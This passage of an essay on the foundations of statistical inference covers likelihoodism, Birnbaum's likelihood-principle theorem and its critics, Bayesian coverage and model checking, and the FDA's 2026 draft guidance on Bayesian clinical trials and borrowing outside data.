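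Fong and colleagues also allow rules that aren't exchangeable, and then there may be no prior to find. Consider an analyst who ignores the uncertainty in the average and always predicts with variance 1. After the first measurement, the second then has variance 1 but the third has variance 1.25, so order matters. The average is still a martingale, and its limit has mean 1.5 and variance

$$\frac14 + \frac19 + \frac1{16} + \cdots \approx 0.645$$

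No single prior could give this variance for every possible measurement, so the distribution is "prior-free" in a strong sense. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) applies the word to martingale posteriors in a more limited sense, meaning only that nobody explicitly specifies a prior on the parameter.

An answer computed without a prior can still be unreliable. The 95% interval from this last rule is (−0.07, 3.07), but intervals computed this way contain the true mean in only 88% of samples. The shortfall almost disappears with 100 measurements. A strict Bayesian would object to the rule because it treats interchangeable measurements differently depending on their order. Fong and colleagues consider the martingale condition a sufficient form of coherence because it keeps the expected final estimate equal to the current one.

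Choosing a prediction rule can bring in as much outside information as choosing a prior. The first rule above pulled the estimate from 1.5 to 0.75, and it would do so whether the analyst derived it from a normal prior or wrote it down without one. However, others can check a prediction rule against the next measurement, but they can't check a prior against θ because nobody ever observes θ.

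## Evidence measured by the likelihood alone

A likelihood ratio requires only two hypotheses that each give the data a definite probability, not a prediction rule or a distribution for θ. In the tea example, the student's result of five correct cups was 7.6 times as probable if she had the talent as if she was guessing. Some philosophers and statisticians, known as likelihoodists, hold that this ratio is all the evidence for one hypothesis over the other. In their view, neither a prior nor an error rate is part of that evidence, because a prior concerns what to believe and an error rate concerns results she might have produced but didn't.

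The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the idea in 1965 as the law of likelihood. Data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. A. W. F. Edwards defended the approach in a 1972 book, and the statistician Richard Royall did so in 1997. Chugg and colleagues note as one attraction that a ratio of 8 means the same with 20 observations as with 200. People often call a ratio of 8 or more strong evidence, though Tokhadze warns in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (2022) that the cut-off is arbitrary.

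Hacking abandoned the law of likelihood in his review of Edwards's book, in a passage that Mayo (2018) quotes in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*. Suppose an army captures an enemy tank with serial number 2176 and knows that the numbers start at 1. The best-supported total is then 2176, whose likelihood is 1.4 times that of 3000. A normal measurement gives the same ratio between the measured value and a value 0.8 standard deviations away. Hacking was not inclined to call the support equally strong in the two cases. Likelihoodists attribute this reluctance to background knowledge, which they count as part of belief.

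### Royall's three questions

Royall distinguished three questions to ask after an observation: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis over another. The law of likelihood applies only to the third. In the screening example, a positive result was ten times as probable for an ill person as for a healthy one. How common the disease is affects the patient's chance of being ill but not this ratio.

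A doctor deciding on treatment also has to consider what the drug does to healthy people. Tokhadze points out that it can be reasonable to prescribe a harmless drug without knowing how common the disease is, but not a dangerous drug.

Royall excluded priors and error rates only from the measure of evidence. According to Mayo, he thought Bayesian posteriors should guide belief and frequentist error rates, sometimes with costs added, should guide action.

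### How often the evidence misleads

Likelihoodists can still calculate how often strong evidence will favor a false hypothesis. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities that two hypotheses give to each possible result, and let A be the set of results that favor the second by a factor of at least k, so that $p_1(y) \ge k\,p_0(y)$. If the first hypothesis is true, the probability of such a result is

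$$\sum_{y \in A} p_0(y) \;\le\; \frac1k \sum_{y \in A} p_1(y) \;\le\; \frac1k$$

The first step uses the definition of A, and the second uses the fact that probabilities add up to at most 1. The true rate is often much lower than the bound. For example, a student who is guessing gets a ratio of 7.6 in favor of talent 3% of the time, while the bound is 13%. E-values extend this bound to more complicated hypotheses.

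The proof requires both hypotheses to be fixed before anyone sees the data. In Royall's example of what can happen otherwise, someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds makes this result certain, so the evidence favors it over a normal deck by a factor of 52. If an analyst names that hypothesis beforehand, a normal deck will produce this misleading evidence with probability 1/52. But an analyst who names the matching trick deck after seeing the card will find a ratio of 52 every time.

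Royall accepted this and said that if people still think the deck is normal, the evidence was strong but not strong enough to overcome their prior beliefs. Mayo objects that a hypothesis deserves more credit if researchers named it in advance than if they found it by searching the data. She argues that a low prior can't explain the difference, because the hypothesis is the same in both cases. She adds that people often find explanations invented after the fact very convincing, so their priors may offer little protection against them.

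Royall is right that the ace is 52 times as probable with the trick deck as with an ordinary deck, regardless of when someone thought of the trick deck. But a reader who sees only the number 52 doesn't learn that any card drawn would have favored some trick deck by the same factor.

### Nine heads and three tails

Researchers can also influence a result by choosing when to stop. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, and someone who suspects that it favors heads gets nine heads and three tails. If the plan was to toss it 12 times, the one-sided P-value is the probability that a fair coin gives at most three tails:

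$$\frac{1 + 12 + 66 + 220}{2^{12}} = \frac{299}{4096} \approx 0.073$$

If the plan was to stop at the third tail, a result at least this extreme means needing 12 or more tosses. This happens when the first 11 include at most two tails:

$$\frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2^{11}} = \frac{67}{2048} \approx 0.033$$

The same 12 tosses therefore count as significant at the 5% level under the second plan but not the first. The likelihoods are

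$$220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$$

One likelihood is four times the other for every θ, so both plans give the same likelihood ratios. Under either plan, the data favor θ = 3/4 over a fair coin by a factor of 4.8. The likelihood principle is the thesis that two data sets with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about θ. If it is true, the choice of plan doesn't affect the evidence about θ here.

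The online text *Explicit beliefs vs. implicit intentions* argues that depending on such plans is worse than depending on a prior. A Bayesian states the prior openly, so others can try a different one, whereas nobody can check afterwards what a researcher intended. Researchers can largely solve this problem by publishing the plan in advance. Mayo defends taking the plan into account because it affects how easily a study produces a false alarm. For example, repeating an ordinary 5% test until it rejects the null hypothesis makes a false alarm more likely.

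At a meeting in 1959, the medical statistician Peter Armitage pressed Leonard Savage on this point. Savage replied with the 1/k bound, which holds under any stopping rule for comparing two values of θ chosen in advance. Mayo calls this a "sleight of hand", because Armitage had asked about θ = 0 against every other value. The bound extends to that case if someone fixes weights for the other values beforehand, as with the e-values that allow early stopping, but then the method uses a distribution over θ. George Barnard, who had taught Savage in 1952 that stopping rules don't matter, said at the same meeting that he now believed this only for comparisons between values fixed in advance.

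### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two principles that many frequentists find acceptable. The first, the sufficiency principle, holds that two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence if they have the same value of a sufficient summary. A summary of the data is sufficient if, given that summary, the remaining details have the same distribution for every θ. With 12 planned tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, because all orders of, say, nine heads and three tails are equally probable whatever θ is.

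The second principle, conditionality, comes from an example that David Cox published in 1958. A coin toss decides which of two instruments will measure θ. One has a standard deviation of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 1,000. Suppose the toss selects the imprecise one, and it reads 2,000. The P-value for θ = 0 is 0.046 for this instrument alone but only 0.023 averaged over both, since the precise instrument would almost never give such a reading if θ were 0. Under the conditionality principle, the precise instrument is irrelevant because nobody used it, and the evidence is the same as if the experimenter had chosen the imprecise one without a coin toss.

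Birnbaum's proof combines these principles, and the two plans for tossing the coin can illustrate it. Imagine that a separate fair coin decides which plan to follow:

1. The result "12-toss plan, nine heads and three tails" has probability ½ × 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The matching result under the third-tail plan has probability ½ × 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³.
2. For someone who knows only that one of these two results occurred, the probability that it came from the 12-toss plan is 220/275, or 80%, whatever θ is. A summary that merges the two results and reports all others in full is therefore sufficient. By the sufficiency principle, the two results carry the same evidence.
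3. By the conditionality principle, each result carries the same evidence as it would if the experimenter had followed that plan without the extra coin.
4. The two plans, carried out separately, therefore give the same evidence.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods. Anyone who accepts both principles must apparently stop using P-values as evidence. Birnbaum later rejected the conclusion, which he called "the monster of the likelihood axiom", because likelihoods alone don't let researchers control how often they will be misled.

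### Objections to the proof

Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, argues that the proof applies two incompatible instructions to one result. In the experiment with the extra coin, merging the two results assigns each the average P-value, 0.053. Under conditionality, as she reads it, the researcher must ignore that average and report 0.073 for the 12-toss plan or 0.033 for the other. If the proof assumes that the two instructions always agree, she says, it assumes its own conclusion.

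Other statisticians responded to Mayo in comments published with her article. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) argues that Birnbaum's conditionality principle requires the evidence to be equal in two situations, whereas Mayo treats it as a rule for preferring one calculation over another. A second comment with the same title denies that the proof makes the evidence depend on an experiment that nobody performed.

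If the principles require equality, P-values can't satisfy both. A researcher who reports 0.053 for both results violates conditionality, and one who reports 0.073 and 0.033 violates sufficiency in the combined experiment. The proof is therefore valid. But a frequentist can accept Cox's advice about the two instruments without accepting both of Birnbaum's equalities, and this part of Mayo's defense holds.

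Michael Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, makes a different objection to linking equalities in a chain, which is that some relations don't carry over from one link to the next. The numbers 2 and 6 have a common factor greater than 1, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 don't. He argues that conditionality doesn't carry over either, and gives an example with two readings, each either 1 or 2. Neither reading alone carries information about θ, so a statistician may condition on either. When both readings are 1, the best-supported value of θ is also 1. If θ really is 1, this estimation method is correct with probability 1/2 given the first reading, but 1/3 given the second.

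Conditionality equates each of these analyses with the full experiment. Chaining these equivalences then equates the analyses with each other, which most frequentists would reject. Evans proves that with such chains, conditionality implies the likelihood principle without sufficiency. He concludes that Birnbaum's theorem needs the extra assumption that chains preserve evidence.

*Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) has since proved versions of the theorem and of Evans's results for finite experiments in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It shows that if a single function assigns a value to the evidence from every experiment, chains of equivalences hold automatically, because two values that equal a third equal each other. The remaining question, which no proof can settle, is whether conditionality should be an equality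 between such values.

Some supporters of the likelihood principle attach less importance to the theorem. *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015) suggests that the principle may be a basic postulate that needs no proof. Gandenberger (2012), in *Evidential Meaning and Methods of Inference*, accepts Birnbaum's proof but doesn't think it threatens frequentist methods as such, because a method can be worth using for reasons other than measuring evidence.

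### Why the prior doesn't decide the dispute

People who disagree about the likelihood principle don't divide into those with a prior and those without one:

| | Keeps the likelihood principle | Breaks the likelihood principle |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a prior | Subjective Bayesian | Objective Bayesian using Jeffreys' rule |
| Uses no prior | Likelihoodist | Frequentist using P-values |

A subjective Bayesian multiplies the same prior by either likelihood, and the factor of 4 cancels in Bayes' theorem. With a flat prior, the posterior mean for θ is 0.71 under both plans. Jeffreys' prior depends on the plan, so the posterior mean is 0.73 with 12 planned tosses and 0.76 with the third-tail rule. The comparison by Chugg and colleagues has the same pattern: likelihood ratios and subjective Bayes factors satisfy the strict form of the principle, while P-values and objective Bayes factors don't. (An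 objective Bayesian who used the flat prior for every plan would satisfy it in this example.)

Likelihoodism is therefore another counterexample to the claim that every method belongs to one of two schools. Likelihoodists reject priors as measures of evidence, as Neyman would, but agree with Savage that the reason for stopping data collection is irrelevant.

### Hypotheses that cover several values

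The law of likelihood compares hypotheses that each give the data one definite probability, such as "the success rate θ is 0.8". It doesn't apply to composite hypotheses such as "θ is above 0.2", which cover many values that give the data different probabilities. In one of Royall's examples, an old treatment succeeds 20% of the time and a new one succeeds in 9 of 17 patients. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the new treatment's success rate is 0.2 or less, with a P-value of about 0.003. Royall objected that the data favor 0.2 over 0.9 by a factor of 22, so they aren't strong evidence for every value above 0.2.

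Mayo answers that rejecting the hypothesis only means inferring that θ is somewhat above 0.2, and nobody would infer 0.9 from 9 successes in 17. Royall could say that the data favor 0.5 over 0.2 or over 0.8. Readers could learn much of what they want to know from a long enough list of such comparisons, but the list wouldn't give one number for the question the doctors asked.

Getting one number requires averaging the likelihood over the values above 0.2, and the result depends on the weights. With equal weights on all values from 0.2 to 1, the data favor "above 0.2" over exactly 0.2 by a factor of 33. With equal weights on only the values from 0.8 to 1, the data favor exactly 0.2 by a factor of 1.8. These weights are a prior on the values within the hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues note that likelihoodists who use such weights tend to prefer objective priors. That makes their measure independent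 of anyone's beliefs, but some of these priors would violate the likelihood principle.

We can avoid weights by using the best-supported value within each hypothesis, which here gives a factor of 91 in favor of "above 0.2". But the 1/k bound then no longer holds in general. For the hypothesis that the deck of cards is some trick deck, this method gives a factor of 52 in its favor whatever card appears. If we put equal weights on the 52 trick decks, any card has a probability of 1/52, as it does with a normal deck. The ratio is 1 only because of these weights, though it agrees with most people's reaction to the example.

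Checking a model raises a related difficulty, since a researcher may ask whether the data fit a model without having a rival model in mind. Royall held that the law of likelihood cannot be used here, because evidence is always comparative.

### From evidence to belief

In *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications*, Gandenberger (2015) says that people want a method to respect the evidence, guide belief or action, and use only inputs that have a basis in evidence. In his view, frequentist methods fail the first requirement because they violate the likelihood principle, likelihoodist methods fail the second, and Bayesian methods fail the third. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, he argues that likelihoodism can't replace the other two approaches because there is no good way to get from likelihoods to beliefs or actions without a prior.

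Tokhadze adapts Gandenberger's counterexample to the obvious rule of believing one hypothesis over another whenever the likelihood ratio reaches some fixed threshold. A machine draws a set of tickets from an urn that holds ten. It may select each ticket by a fair coin toss, or it may be built to draw one particular set every time. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, so whichever set appears is 1,024 times as probable if the machine was built to draw it as it is if the machine is random. If the threshold is 1,000, anyone who follows the rule will stop believing that the machine is random after one draw, even if it is. With enough tickets, the same happens for any fixed threshold.

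One reply is that evidence and belief are separate questions, so a measure of one needn't settle the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober advises using Bayes' theorem when there is empirical support for a prior, and otherwise reporting only the evidence. This is consistent, but Sober admits that nobody has such support for a prior on a general theory like Einstein's, so scientists who followed his advice could not say whether to believe such a theory.

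Tokhadze thinks likelihoodists can do better. Bayes' theorem implies that

$$\frac{\Pr(A \mid \text{data})}{\Pr(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{data} \mid A)}{\Pr(\text{data} \mid B)} \times \frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)}$$

To conclude that one hypothesis is now more probable than another, a scientist needs only the ratio of their priors, not the priors themselves. Tokhadze's example concerns why people approve of diverting a runaway trolley with a switch, so that it kills one person instead of five, but object to pushing someone in front of it to save the five. Brain scans fit one explanation, that pushing provokes more emotion, better than another, that people apply a single moral rule to both cases. A scientist who found the two explanations about equally plausible beforehand can now consider the first more probable, without saying how probable either one is. Tokhadze thinks scientists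 can sometimes judge such ratios objectively, by comparing theories' simplicity and past accuracy, but concedes that in other cases they can't.

This requires less than a full prior when there may be other explanations nobody has thought of. When the two hypotheses are the only possibilities, as in the tea example, the ratio determines both priors, so specifying it is equivalent to specifying a full prior.

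Tokhadze also proposes letting the threshold vary with the problem, so that it could be above 1,024 for the urn, but someone has to choose it. Suppose a Bayesian gives the random machine a probability of one half and divides the other half equally among the 1,024 fixed sets. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favor of the random machine over any particular set. This Bayesian needs a likelihood ratio above 1,024 to consider that set more probable than the random machine, so the threshold contains the same information as the prior odds.

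## Bayesian methods judged by their error rates

Anyone can calculate how often a method that uses a prior goes wrong, although likelihoodists leave error rates out of the measure of evidence and a strict subjective Bayesian can ignore them altogether. In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, a blog post of March 2026, Gelman credits the statistician Donald Rubin with the observation that Bayesian statistics produces inferences from data and assumptions, while frequentist statistics evaluates inferences from any source.

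### Coverage at one value and on average

For a single measurement Y = θ + Z and the standard normal prior, the posterior has mean Y/2 and variance ½. The 95% credible interval is therefore Y/2 ± 1.386. It contains θ if Y/2 is within 1.386 of θ. Doubling both sides and replacing Y by θ + Z turns this condition into |Z − θ| ≤ 2.77. For a fixed θ, the coverage is

$$\Pr(\theta - 2.77 \le Z \le \theta + 2.77)$$

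where Z is standard normal. If θ = 0, Z has to lie between −2.77 and 2.77, which happens in 99.4% of samples. If θ = 3, it has to lie between 0.23 and 5.77, which happens in 41%. Coverage drops below 95% once θ is more than 1.13 from zero, and the prior gives such values a probability of 26%.

When θ varies according to the prior, Z − θ is normal with variance 2. Its standard deviation is √2, so 2.77 is 1.96 standard deviations, and the average coverage is exactly 95%.

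This average is 95% for every 95% Bayesian interval. The posterior probability that θ is in the interval is 95% whatever the data are, so averaging over all possible data also gives 95%. But the argument assumes that the true values follow the prior. If their standard deviation is 2, twice the prior's, average coverage falls to 78%. Gelman calls the 95% result trivial because it depends on this assumption. A frequency check can reveal a fault only if it uses something other than the analyst's prior, such as a fixed value of θ or a different distribution.

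### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

More data reduce the difference between the two kinds of coverage. At θ = 3, the credible interval's coverage rises from 41% with one measurement to 86% with ten and 94% with a hundred. A theorem named after Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises explains why. For n independent observations and one parameter with true value θ₀,

$$\sup_A \left|\,\Pr(\theta \in A \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \;-\; N\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\ \tfrac{1}{n\,I(\theta_0)}\right)\!(A)\,\right| \;\to\; 0$$

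in probability. Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, I is the Fisher information in one observation, and the left-hand side is the largest disagreement between the posterior and a normal distribution about the probability of any set A. The normal distribution doesn't depend on the prior. In repeated samples, the maximum likelihood estimate itself varies around θ₀ with the same variance, so the coverage of a 95% credible interval approaches 95%.

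The theorem requires the model to be correct and smooth, with positive Fisher information, and the data must be able to distinguish θ₀ from values far away. The prior needs a continuous, positive density around θ₀, because if the prior rules out the true value, the posterior does too, however much data there is. Finally, θ₀ can't lie on the edge of the allowed range. In Fraser's example, the mean could not be negative and was zero, so the Bayesian lower bound would be wrong every time, even with a million measurements.

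Errors from a wrong model also persist as data accumulate. If each measurement has variance 4 but the analyst assumes 1, coverage settles at about 67%. The ordinary confidence interval from the same model has the same problem. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes a wrong model as more troublesome than a wrong prior when the number of parameters is finite, because the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows.

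### Too many unknowns

The number of parameters also has to stay fixed while the data accumulate. Suppose there are 100 unknown means, each measured once and each with a standard normal prior. A 95% credible region for the whole list is a ball around the 100 posterior means with a squared radius of about 62. If the squares of the true means average 2 instead of the average of 1 implied by the prior, this ball contains the true list in only about 5% of samples. The 95% credible interval for a single mean of √2 has 91% coverage. The prior's small error has the same direction in all 100 problems and adds up, whereas the noise partly averages out. Adding more means, each measured once, makes the coverage worse.

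James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published a harder example in 1997. Suppose a survey team wants to know what share ψ of a population would answer yes to a question. It draws n people at random and knows a long list of characteristics X for each. It then interviews each person with a probability π(X) that it chose and that never falls below some minimum. Let R be 1 for people it interviews and 0 for the others, let Y be 1 for a yes, and let θ(X) be the unknown probability that someone with characteristics X says yes.

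A frequentist can use the estimate

$$\hat\psi = \frac1n \sum_i \frac{R_i\,Y_i}{\pi(X_i)}$$

in which someone who had a one-in-ten chance of an interview counts for ten people. Its expected value is the average of π(X) θ(X)/π(X), which is ψ. The error shrinks like 1/√n however complicated the function θ is, and nobody has to estimate that function.

A Bayesian needs a prior over the whole function θ. The interview probabilities π enter the likelihood as known factors that don't involve θ, so they cancel in Bayes' theorem. If the prior doesn't depend on π, neither does the posterior.

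This can lead to a badly wrong answer. Suppose half the population has a 90% chance of an interview and an 80% chance of saying yes, and the other half has chances of 10% and 20%. The true share is 50%, but 74% of the people interviewed say yes. If the list of characteristics is so long that no two people match, a Bayesian who treats the values of θ(X) as independent draws from one population with an unknown mean will conclude that the share is about 74%. More interviews only narrow the interval around that figure. Robins and Ritov proved that when θ can be arbitrarily irregular, no method that ignores π is reliable for every θ.

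Bayesians can reply that the prior should depend on π. If the prior allows people with different interview probabilities to have different average answers, the posterior estimates are 80% in one group and 20% in the other, which gives 50% overall. That prior makes sense if the analyst suspects that the team sought out people it expected to say yes. An analyst who is sure that π is unrelated to the answers would adopt this prior only for its error rate, as with the matching priors described earlier.

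### Calibrated Bayes

Rubin argued in 1984 that applied Bayesians should care about such frequency calculations. Roderick Little later promoted a similar position under the name calibrated Bayes. In this approach, a statistician uses Bayes' theorem for inference within a model, but uses frequentist ideas to develop and check the model. The statistician aims for credible intervals that also have roughly the right coverage, and treats the error rate as a reason to trust or distrust the answer obtained using the prior.

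Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, develop the idea of model checking. They treat the prior as a model assumption that the data can contradict, rather than as a record of anyone's beliefs. They note that most statisticians don't believe their models are true, so their real degree of belief in the entire range of θ is zero. They compare the prior to the penalties in ridge regression and the lasso.

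To check a model, they simulate new data from the fitted version:

$$p(y^{rep} \mid y) = \int p(y^{rep} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta$$

and see whether the real data look like the simulated data. Suppose the single measurement had been 6 instead of 1.5. The posterior under the standard normal prior has mean 3 and variance ½, so a replicated measurement is normal with mean 3 and variance 1.5. It exceeds 6 with a probability of only 0.7%, which suggests that something is wrong with the model. The check is a mild one, because the posterior has already moved toward the measurement. Before the data arrived, the same model gave a measurement above 6 a probability of about 0.001%. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a dispute over whether checks of this kind have enough power.

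Their main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. The first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed this was wrong. A larger model showed that the gap in voting between rich and poor people was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers never calculated the probability that either model was true.

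A strict Bayesian would object that someone who changes the prior after a failed check is using the data twice, as Lindley said of empirical Bayes. Gelman and Shalizi reply that Bayes' theorem can only redistribute probability among the models an analyst has already thought of. If all of them are false, the posterior settles on the one closest to the data by a measure based on likelihood, and that model may still give poor values for the quantities of interest. The statistician needs something other than the theorem to notice this. I find this a convincing reason to run checks, though a failed check doesn't show whether the prior or the likelihood is at fault. Gelman and Shalizi concede that a prior has observable consequences only together with a likelihood. A measurement of 6 might mean that the prior is too narrow or that the instrument is less accurate than advertised.

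This use of priors makes it hard to define the schools by their aims, as Larry Wasserman has tried to do. In his definition, Bayesians analyze subjective beliefs and offer no frequency guarantees, while frequentists build procedures with guarantees and don't pretend to represent anyone's beliefs. Gelman accepted the description of frequentists but rejected the one of Bayesians. He said the priors in his work are no more subjective than the normal distributions and logistic regressions in frequentist textbooks. Wasserman replied that by "subjective" he had only meant probabilities that aren't long-run frequencies.

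Wasserman's definition does not mention priors, so it correctly counts Pratt's intervals as frequentist. But it does not cover someone who reports a posterior, disclaims belief in the prior, and tests the result against frequencies. A reader of Gelman's 2026 post offered a more flexible version, in which Bayesians restrict how an answer is reached and frequentists restrict the answer itself. A statistician can then accept both restrictions, either one, or neither.

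### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, is for companies that want to use Bayesian methods in the main analysis of a trial. It calls the prior "the main feature distinguishing Bayesian from frequentist approaches", but also describes trials that use a Bayesian analysis within "an overall frequentist inferential framework".

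In an ordinary trial, the FDA almost always expects a one-sided Type I error rate of at most 2.5% across all the main hypotheses. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

$$\Pr(d > a \mid \text{data}) > c$$

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The FDA describes two broad ways to choose the criterion and evaluate the design:

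| | Calibrated to Type I error | Not calibrated to Type I error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical trial | Complex adaptive design, or a prior meant to carry no outside information | Prior that brings in outside data |
| Basis for choosing c | Type I error rate of at most 2.5% | An acceptable probability that the drug doesn't work, or the smallest expected loss |
| How designers judge performance | For fixed sizes of effect | Averaged over one or more priors |

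The first column uses frequencies at fixed values, like the 41% at θ = 3, and the second uses averages, like the 95%. For uncalibrated trials, the FDA distinguishes between the analysis prior, which enters the final posterior, and design priors, which supply the true effects in simulations. Designers should try several design priors, including pessimistic ones. They can then report, for example, the proportion of simulated successes in which the drug really worked.

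A company can use the second approach only if the FDA agrees. The company has to fix the prior in advance, justify it, and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. If the prior uses outside data, the company must also explain why those data are relevant and whether a trial without them is feasible. It has to look for unfavorable as well as favorable evidence, and to simulate what happens if the new data conflict with the prior, including the case where the drug has no effect.

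The FDA expects companies to discount outside data in many cases. For a trial in children, the adult results might meet the success criterion by themselves, and then the children's data could hardly affect the outcome. One remedy is a mixture prior, which gives part of its weight to the adult results and the rest to a vague distribution. If the children respond very differently from the adults, Bayes' theorem shifts weight to the vague part. Companies should also state how many patients' worth of data the prior represents.

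The FDA advises against measuring a prior's influence by how much it raises the Type I error rate. That rate is calculated assuming the treatment has no effect, which conflicts with a prior that assumes there is one. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek support this reasoning and call the change a major break from the past. They still want readers to see how much the prior affected the result. In *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), Gelman responds to Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming and colleagues, who fear that trials will lose their objectivity if companies use their own priors. Gelman agrees that a bad prior can give a bad posterior, and that reports should include a result without the informative prior.

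The approach has a precedent in a trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022. The trial used a Bayesian model to add data from an earlier trial. But most successful Bayesian submissions have controlled Type I error, according to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), which identifies none that the FDA approved on uncalibrated posterior probabilities alone.

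The guidance is not binding. The FDA invited comments until March 13, 2026, and doesn't appear to have issued a final version. In September, *bayprior* (2026), which presents software for documenting priors, still called it a draft.

### Why outside data can't raise power under strict control

Companies want to use outside data mainly to get more power from fewer patients. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, show that outside data typically can't increase power if the Type I error rate has to stay within its usual limit.

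In one example, doctors test a drug in 40 children, and the drug is of no interest if only 20% respond. Under a standard 5% test, the trial succeeds if at least 13 children respond, and the actual Type I error rate is 4.3%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded to the same drug. Suppose the doctors start from Jeffreys' prior, count the adults as if they were children, and require a 95% posterior probability that the response rate is above 20%. The trial then succeeds if at least 11 children respond. This raises the power from 42% to 69% if the children's true response rate is 30%. However, it also raises the Type I error rate, which is calculated at a true rate of 20%, from 4.3% to 16%. The doctors can bring the error rate back under 5% by requiring a posterior probability of 99%, but the threshold then returns to 13 children and the power to 42%.

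The adult results are already fixed when the children's trial begins, so any rule for using them amounts to a list of the children's results that count as success. Such a rule is therefore a test based on the children's data. For one-sided hypotheses about a response rate, there is a uniformly most powerful test, which has the highest possible power at every rate above 20% among tests with the same Type I error rate. A rule that uses the adult data can at best match that power.

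A rule that borrows from the adults only if the children resemble them doesn't avoid the problem. Even when the children's true rate is 20%, 11 or 12 of them will sometimes respond by chance. They then resemble the adults, so the rule borrows when it shouldn't.

The result requires a most powerful test, which exists for many standard one-sided comparisons. For many two-sided comparisons, a similar result holds among tests that are at least as likely to reject a false null hypothesis as a true one. The original result also treats the outside data as fixed. If they were random and came from the same distribution as the new data, pooling them could raise power, but the two trials would then in effect be a single trial.

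*Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations. The calibrated test has the same power whatever the prior, while the uncalibrated rule has more power with a favorable prior but also makes more Type I errors. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to use outside data must replace strict Type I error control with another standard. The researchers behind TIGRIS, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, say in *Bayesian methods* that they plan to use a favorable prior from an earlier trial and accept a Type I error rate above 5%, because a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power.

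### Which error to control

In a November 2026 blog post, *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, Viele accepts the goal of approving fewer useless drugs but questions how regulators pursue it. He compares several operations for patients of two types that doctors can't tell apart. One operation kills 2.5% of each type, and another kills 0.5% of the first type and 4% of the second. A rule that no type may have a death rate above 2.5% excludes the second operation, even though that operation causes fewer deaths overall if more than 43% of patients are of the first type.

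Viele's argument concerns trials that borrow data only for the control group. Suppose the average outcome in each group has a standard error of 1, and past control patients provide a third average that is equally precise. The analyst averages the two control results and declares a benefit if the treated group does better by at least 2.40, which corresponds to a posterior probability of 97.5% under a flat prior. Without the past patients, the Type I error rate is 2.5%, and the power to detect a true benefit of 3 is 56%. With them, both depend on whether the new patients would have fared like the old ones under the control treatment:

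| New patients compared with past controls | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 worse | 0.5% | 54% |
| The same | 1.6% | 70% |
| 1 better | 4.5% | 84% |
| 2 better | 10.5% | 92% |

If the past controls are a good match, borrowing from them reduces false positives and raises power. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because strict control requires a rate of at most 2.5% in every row. If the differences between new and past patients are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of at most 1, the Type I error rate averages at most 2.5%. Someone has to judge how large the differences are likely to be, and that judgment is a prior. Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, suggest that changing the likelihood may be better than adjusting the test if the main worry is that an assumption fails.

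In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell objects to imposing the Type I standard on Bayesian decisions at all. Harrell thinks doctors need to know the probability that a positive result is false, which the posterior provides and the Type I error rate doesn't. He argues that adjusting a Bayesian design for repeated looks at the data confuses these two quantities, because a posterior probability is valid whenever it is computed and later data only make it out of date. In his simulations, a frequentist design with such adjustments needed, on average, more than twice as many patients as a Bayesian design to reach a decision.

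*Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) disputes the claim that Bayesian trials are immune to repeated looks at the data. The disagreement is about whose prior to use. For example, a company might take independent measurements of a drug's effect θ, with a standard normal prior for θ, and declare success once the posterior probability that θ is positive reaches 97.5%. If true effects follow that prior, at most 2.5% of its declared successes are wrong, however often it looks. A skeptical reviewer thinks that half of such drugs have no effect and that the effects of the other half follow the company's prior. With one look after 100 measurements, the reviewer expects about 6% of the successes to be wrong. If the company looks after every measurement and can continue indefinitely, the reviewer expects two thirds to be wrong, because every trial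 of a drug with no effect eventually crosses the threshold.

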